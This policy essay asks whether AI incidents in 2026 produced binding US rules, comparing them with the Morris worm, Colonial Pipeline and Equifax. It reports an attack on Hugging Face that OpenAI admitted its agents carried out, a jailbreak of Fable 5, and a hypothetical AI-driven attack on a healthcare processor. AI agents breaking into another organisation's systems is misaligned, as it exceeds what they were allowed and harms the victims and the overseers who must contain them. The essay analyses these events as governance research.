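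Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress. It could help members agree on the facts, though it can't compel companies to provide them.

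Public opinion gives the new majority some encouragement. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some may have been thinking mainly of electricity bills or jobs, so the poll doesn't show support for any particular safety rule.

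### What was binding in early December

Congress is not known to have enacted any law after the attack that required AI developers to contain their agents, report incidents or submit new models for review. The accord was voluntary, and the task force had no power of its own to punish a company. None of the six bills had been confirmed for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

Older federal laws on hacking and unfair business practices still applied, though with the uncertainty about intent described above. In June, before the attack, CISA had ordered civilian agencies to repair their most dangerous software flaws first, because AI was helping attackers exploit them faster. The order bound only those agencies.

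State law gave developers more specific duties. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections, six more than before, so further state laws may come sooner than a federal one.

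## When does an incident turn voluntary measures into mandatory ones?

Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no binding federal rule had resulted from it. But twice in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed binding measures within weeks of an incident that involved no computer break-in. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why some shocks change the law and others don't, mostly by looking at oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents.

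### Why some disasters change the law

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed his theory of policymaking by interviewing people who worked on federal health and transport policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the theory's three "streams". The first is the problems competing for officials' attention. The second is proposals, which specialists often work on for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, meaning who holds power, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public will accept.

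A disaster can draw officials' attention to a problem, but it doesn't supply a workable proposal or the votes to pass it. A new law becomes likely when someone brings all three together, and the opportunity to do that rarely lasts long.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) examines why some disasters affect policy more than others. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and Americans saw dying birds and blackened beaches on television. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for 14 years, but it passed a law within 17 months. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

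Public attention alone is not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which regularly dominate US news but don't often change policy, because each side promotes its own account of the cause. They also cite research finding that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change, and that such opportunities more often come from repeated experience of the same problem.

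Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, explains that supporters of a new rule try to link it to an event while people are alarmed, and opponents try to slow the process until people start to think about the costs. He concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not guarantee change.

This research suggests five questions that an observer could answer soon after an incident, before knowing how the government will respond:

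- **Are there visible victims?** Reporters can identify people who were hurt, or the public feels the damage directly.
- **Is there a clear culprit?** Officials can say within weeks who was responsible, with evidence that most people accept.
- **Is a proposal ready?** Somebody had drafted a bill or rule on the subject before the incident.
- **Does an agency already have legal authority?** It can issue a binding order without a new statute.
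- **Is there organised opposition?** Influential companies, officials or campaigners are working against the measure.

Legal authority gets less attention in research on Congress, but it greatly affects how quickly voluntary measures can become mandatory, because an agency that has it can require them without a vote in Congress.

### Three incidents before AI

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that slowed or disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency paid for a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which became known as CERT. The centre could warn and advise computer owners but couldn't compel them to act. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a jury convicted him in 1990. But no agency had general authority over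 the security of private computers, and few people were asking for an agency to have it. Most of the victims were universities and laboratories, whose problems the public barely noticed.

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel because criminals had locked some of the company's computers and demanded a ransom. Drivers queued for petrol, and within three days the FBI had named DarkSide as the group responsible.

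The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding directive to pipeline companies 20 days after the shutdown. The directive required them to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who was always available, and compare their security with guidelines that had been voluntary until then. A second directive in July required specific protections. The TSA could act this quickly because a 2001 law, passed after the September 11 attacks, lets it issue emergency directives on transport security without first asking for public comment. The agency also had its own voluntary guidelines to start from.

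Most other industries had no regulator with that power. Congress took ten months to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022. By then officials also had to consider an earlier Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds and possible cyberattacks connected with the war in Ukraine. The act requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA has issued a final rule. CISA proposed one in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline, and postponed the final rule to May 2026, more than four years after the act became law.

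The Equifax breach had far more victims than the Colonial Pipeline attack, but Congress never passed a general data security law in response. In September 2017 the credit-reporting company announced that hackers had taken personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. The company had failed to fix a flaw, although a repair had been available since March. The chief executive resigned within three weeks, and several congressional committees held hearings. Data security bills had been circulating for more than a decade, but members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether consumers should be able to sue. Business groups lobbied on both points. The main result was a narrower law in May 2018 that made it free to freeze a credit file.

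The number of people affected is therefore a poor guide to whether mandatory measures follow. An empty petrol station causes problems immediately, while a stolen Social Security number may never cause its owner any trouble. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) reports a similar remark by Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo, who told a conference that the biggest event doesn't always drive new regulation.

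### Three incidents in 2026

In June, a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with no known victims led within days to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Officials had an obvious company to address and used a familiar form of letter, though lawyers disputed whether the law allowed it. The order took effect before opponents could organise.

It was clear who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had done it. Several bills were also ready or nearly ready. But the attack mostly damaged one company, the public felt none of it, no agency had clear authority to make developers contain their agents, and the President opposed new rules. Seventy-five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the result was a voluntary accord, and the bills were still before Congress.

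#### The Nvidia scandal

The other binding measure of 2026 followed a scandal involving a company executive. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American AI chips had been renting them abroad, and it was unclear whether the law allowed this. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet this demand. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites one think tank's estimate that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

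One company renting out chips was Singapore-based Megaspeed, which had bought more than $4.8 billion worth from Nvidia in two years. The Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024 for possible export violations. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China.

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times alleged that American intelligence officials had judged Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. According to Lau and colleagues, he acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that NPR had not independently verified the claims about Alice Huang, and that nobody knew whether she had influenced Jensen Huang's lobbying for looser controls on sales to China.

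BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips 17 days after the New York Times report, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS also added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said several agencies wanted the company listed earlier, according to The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). President Trump suggested Commerce had held back to avoid a rift with China.

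The 132-page rule came only 17 days after the scandal, but officials had already been working on it for months. In March, Commerce proposed a licensing system for chip exports, then dropped it little more than a week later after industry objected. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that by late August the department was preparing a rule on remote access. The House had also passed its own bill on the subject in January.

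The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. NPR reports that the administration had resisted further restrictions until then, and The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) says Nvidia had reportedly lobbied against this one. The scandal damaged the credibility of Nvidia, the rule's most powerful opponent, and made delay embarrassing for the Commerce Department. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help the department answer its critics.

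The scandal fits Kingdon's description of a powerful symbol, which, like a disaster, can draw attention to a problem. He thought a symbol usually reinforces something already under way. But the scandal's effect is hard to isolate because Democrats, who were promising investigations, won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, between the first report and the rule.

The binding rule may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule would be "a pretty big shift" if officials enforced it even half-heartedly. The first real test will come in February 2027, when existing data centres must have their licences.

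The table gives an answer to each of the five questions for all six incidents.

| Incident | Visible victims | Clear culprit | Ready proposal | Existing authority | Organised opposition | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Few outside research | Yes | No | Only to prosecute | Little | Voluntary centre within weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pipelines | Weak at first | Binding directive in 20 days; wider law in ten months |
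| Equifax, 2017 | Many, but harm mostly hidden | The company, for its security; the hackers only later | Yes | Partial | Strong | No general law; free credit freezes in eight months |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026 | No | An obvious company to address | Only a standard form of letter | Disputed | No time to organise | Binding order within days |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | One company | Yes | Yes | No clear authority | Strong, including the President | Voluntary accord in 75 days; no law by December |
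| Nvidia scandal, 2026 | No | Disputed allegations | Yes | Mostly | Suddenly weaker | Binding rule in 17 days |

### Do existing authority and a foreign adversary explain the difference?

Both binding measures of 2026 relied on export-control law, so officials didn't have to persuade Congress and could present each measure as protection against foreigners. In the attack on Hugging Face, one American company harmed another, and no comparable law covered that.

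Legal authority and a foreign adversary are hard to separate as explanations, because export-control law applies only when something might reach a foreign person or country. Two older cases weakly suggest that legal authority matters more. The TSA's pipeline directives bound American companies, and the agency could have issued them even if the hackers had been American. After the Equifax breach, the Justice Department charged four members of China's military, and Congress still passed no general law. But the charges came in February 2020, 29 months after Equifax announced the breach, when most people had stopped paying attention, so an earlier accusation might have had more effect.

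Legal authority wasn't enough to make officials act, either. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List well before November. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell says the Commerce Secretary received a classified warning about the company in May. Officials also had the power to list Chinese laboratories for distillation, and they had a foreign adversary to blame, but they are not known to have listed any laboratory for that reason. In both cases, they had to weigh the benefits of listing against relations with Beijing.

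After the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump had more legal power than he used. He could have tried to impose reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in 2023, if Congress had kept the act's powers in force. Most of them expire unless Congress renews them. He chose an accord instead. Doing little was easier because no law specifically covered AI agents, but it was still a political choice.

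The most plausible reading is that politics determines whether the government acts, and its existing authority limits how fast it can. In September, Trump could still present a voluntary accord as a sufficient answer to the Hugging Face attack. By November, doing nothing had become politically damaging for the administration itself.

Three cases can't establish this. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and even the six cases in the table cover at most six. Some of the answers are matters of judgement, and the 2026 cases all come from one administration with strong views on regulation. A fair test would also need to include incidents that people have forgotten because they led to nothing.

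It is also too soon to say that the Hugging Face attack failed to change the law. Birkland looks for an event's effects over roughly two years, which here means until July 2028. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, it would pass a law in December 2027.

### One attack with three possible causes

Suppose that in March 2027 a cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI model disables a company that processes prescriptions and payments for thousands of American hospitals and pharmacies. Patients can't get their medicine for a week, and some die. The target is realistic, because in February 2024 a ransomware attack on one such company, Change Healthcare, disrupted American healthcare for weeks.

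The President would be under pressure to act on the day of the incident, perhaps before anyone knew who was responsible. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, the public waited five days to learn whose agents had carried it out.

#### A foreign state with a stolen or copied model

The President would have the most options if a foreign state was responsible. A 2015 order lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners behind serious cyberattacks. BIS can put them on the Entity List, and the military can try to disable the computers they use. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within 25 days, and President Obama announced new sanctions two weeks later. None of these measures would require officials to prove how the state got the model.

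Only Congress could create a general and lasting duty for developers to protect their model weights or report a theft. It might well do so if investigators showed that the weights used in an incident came from an American company with poor security.

Requiring an export licence for weights would not prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the requirement. Limits on chip exports wouldn't help much, since a state has more than enough chips to run a few copies of a model. If the attackers had instead copied the model by training another one on its answers, even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped them. An "is informed" letter to the American developer would be quick, but it would cut off the developer's legitimate customers and leave the attackers with their copy.

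#### Criminals with an open-weight model

The President could order sanctions on the criminals, and the FBI could try to arrest them or seize the ransom. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid.

The federal government's power to make potential victims improve their defences would depend on the industry. The TSA can quickly issue directives to pipelines, railways and airlines, but not to hospitals. Stretching another law to fill such a gap is risky. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, under its existing drinking-water powers. Three states and two industry groups challenged the requirement in court. A federal appeals court suspended it in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

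Congress could set security standards for hospitals and pay for improvements at those that can't afford them. It could also restrict the release of model weights, though developers would probably argue that this violated their right to free speech. Such a law might keep the next dangerous model off the internet, but it wouldn't remove the model the criminals already have.

If the model came from China, officials might be tempted to blame China for the attack. They could sanction the laboratory that published the model, even though the laboratory may have known nothing about the attack. A ban on Chinese models in federal agencies would be similarly easy to announce, but it would not have protected the pharmacies.

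#### A developer's own agents

The President would have the fewest legal powers if an American developer's agents had caused the damage during a test. He could ask the company to stop, and it almost certainly would. He could also suspend its federal contracts, and the Justice Department and the FTC could investigate. He might be able to demand information under the Defense Production Act.

Sanctions would not help, because IEEPA covers only threats that come at least substantially from abroad. An export-control letter would be a poor substitute for a shutdown order. The June letter shut down Anthropic's models only because the company couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A research model has few users, and its developer knows them all, so the developer could exclude its foreign employees and let the Americans continue the same test.

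A review before release might also miss the cause, since the developer might never have intended to release the model. Criminal charges would also be difficult. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even though he hadn't meant to cause damage. The developer's staff might not have meant to do either.

Congress would have to create most of the relevant powers, such as the authority to order a shutdown, duties to contain agents and report incidents, and clear liability rules. Congress would be more likely to act than after the attack on Hugging Face, because people would have died and American law could reach the responsible company.

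Most of the orders a president could issue on the first day would therefore target foreigners, whatever caused the incident. A president who issued them before the cause was known might appear decisive while the developer's other agents were still running.

### Waiting for harm and legislating in haste

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident that does limited harm but reveals a greater danger. Some see such incidents as the most realistic route to binding rules. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments find it hard to justify rules against hypothetical dangers. After an incident, advocates can ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened.

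Waiting for such an incident means that somebody must suffer harm first, and the harm may not be limited. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people must already understand a danger to recognise an incident as a warning. This fits Kingdon's theory, since a disaster usually doesn't change policy unless a proposal is already available.

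An incident might even make developers hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors racing to build a very powerful AI system, in which the winner gets nearly everything. Both would lose the same amount, D, in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. An incident that raises their estimate of D makes winning and losing worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change the incentive to be first.

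The result can be worse if each developer thinks it is more careful than its competitor. Suppose each believes that it would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won, and that its competitor would have a 10 per cent chance. If D is the loss from a disaster, each expects to avoid a loss of 0.05 × D by winning, so a higher D gives it more reason to race. The model suggests that a warning shot slows the race only if it leads to something that changes the incentives, such as liability for the harm.

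The model leaves out a lot, including the customers, employees and reputations that real developers could lose. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. But the model's logic resembles the argument, common in Washington, that America can't risk pausing because China won't pause.

Others think lawmakers could act before a disaster. *Warning shots*, a post written after the Hugging Face attack, argues that smaller incidents and public statements by experts might be enough, because politicians who understood that a single AI incident could kill everyone would not want to wait for one. That depends on persuading them of a claim that many still reject. People may also stop listening to advocates who describe every minor incident as a warning.

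Rules written after a disaster can also cause problems. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. The NSA later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Congress gave that section an expiry date but kept extending it, so a time limit is only a partial safeguard.

Technical rules can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Pipeline companies complained that the TSA's second directive prescribed measures that didn't suit their equipment. A year later, the agency replaced much of it with a version that set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. The chip rule took effect before the public could comment, and BIS also claimed that some of the remote access it restricted had been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "significant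 but contestable". But moving quickly gave Chinese companies less time to reserve computing power abroad before a rule arrived, which Reuters reported on 12 November they were already trying to do.

Preparation can reduce both dangers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers how a crisis could lead to international coordination and recommends ways to prepare for one. *When have warning shots led to international*, an essay on past agreements, lists solutions prepared in advance among the conditions for success, along with clear attribution, harm that crosses borders and aligned political interests. In the United States, legislators could hold hearings on a bill, hear objections and correct its mistakes before an attack makes them want to pass it quickly.

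A duty to report incidents would help more than most other measures, because it would let officials learn from small failures. DeLeo and colleagues point out that evidence of a problem, when it builds up quickly, can push the issue onto the agenda much as a disaster can. Outside groups such as METR can now count only the incidents they know about. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

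Congress would have to write such a duty differently from the one it passed after Colonial Pipeline. That law left the details to a rule that CISA was still writing years later. A statute on AI incidents could impose a simple duty immediately, such as notifying CISA within 72 hours if an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, and leave the harder definitions for later.
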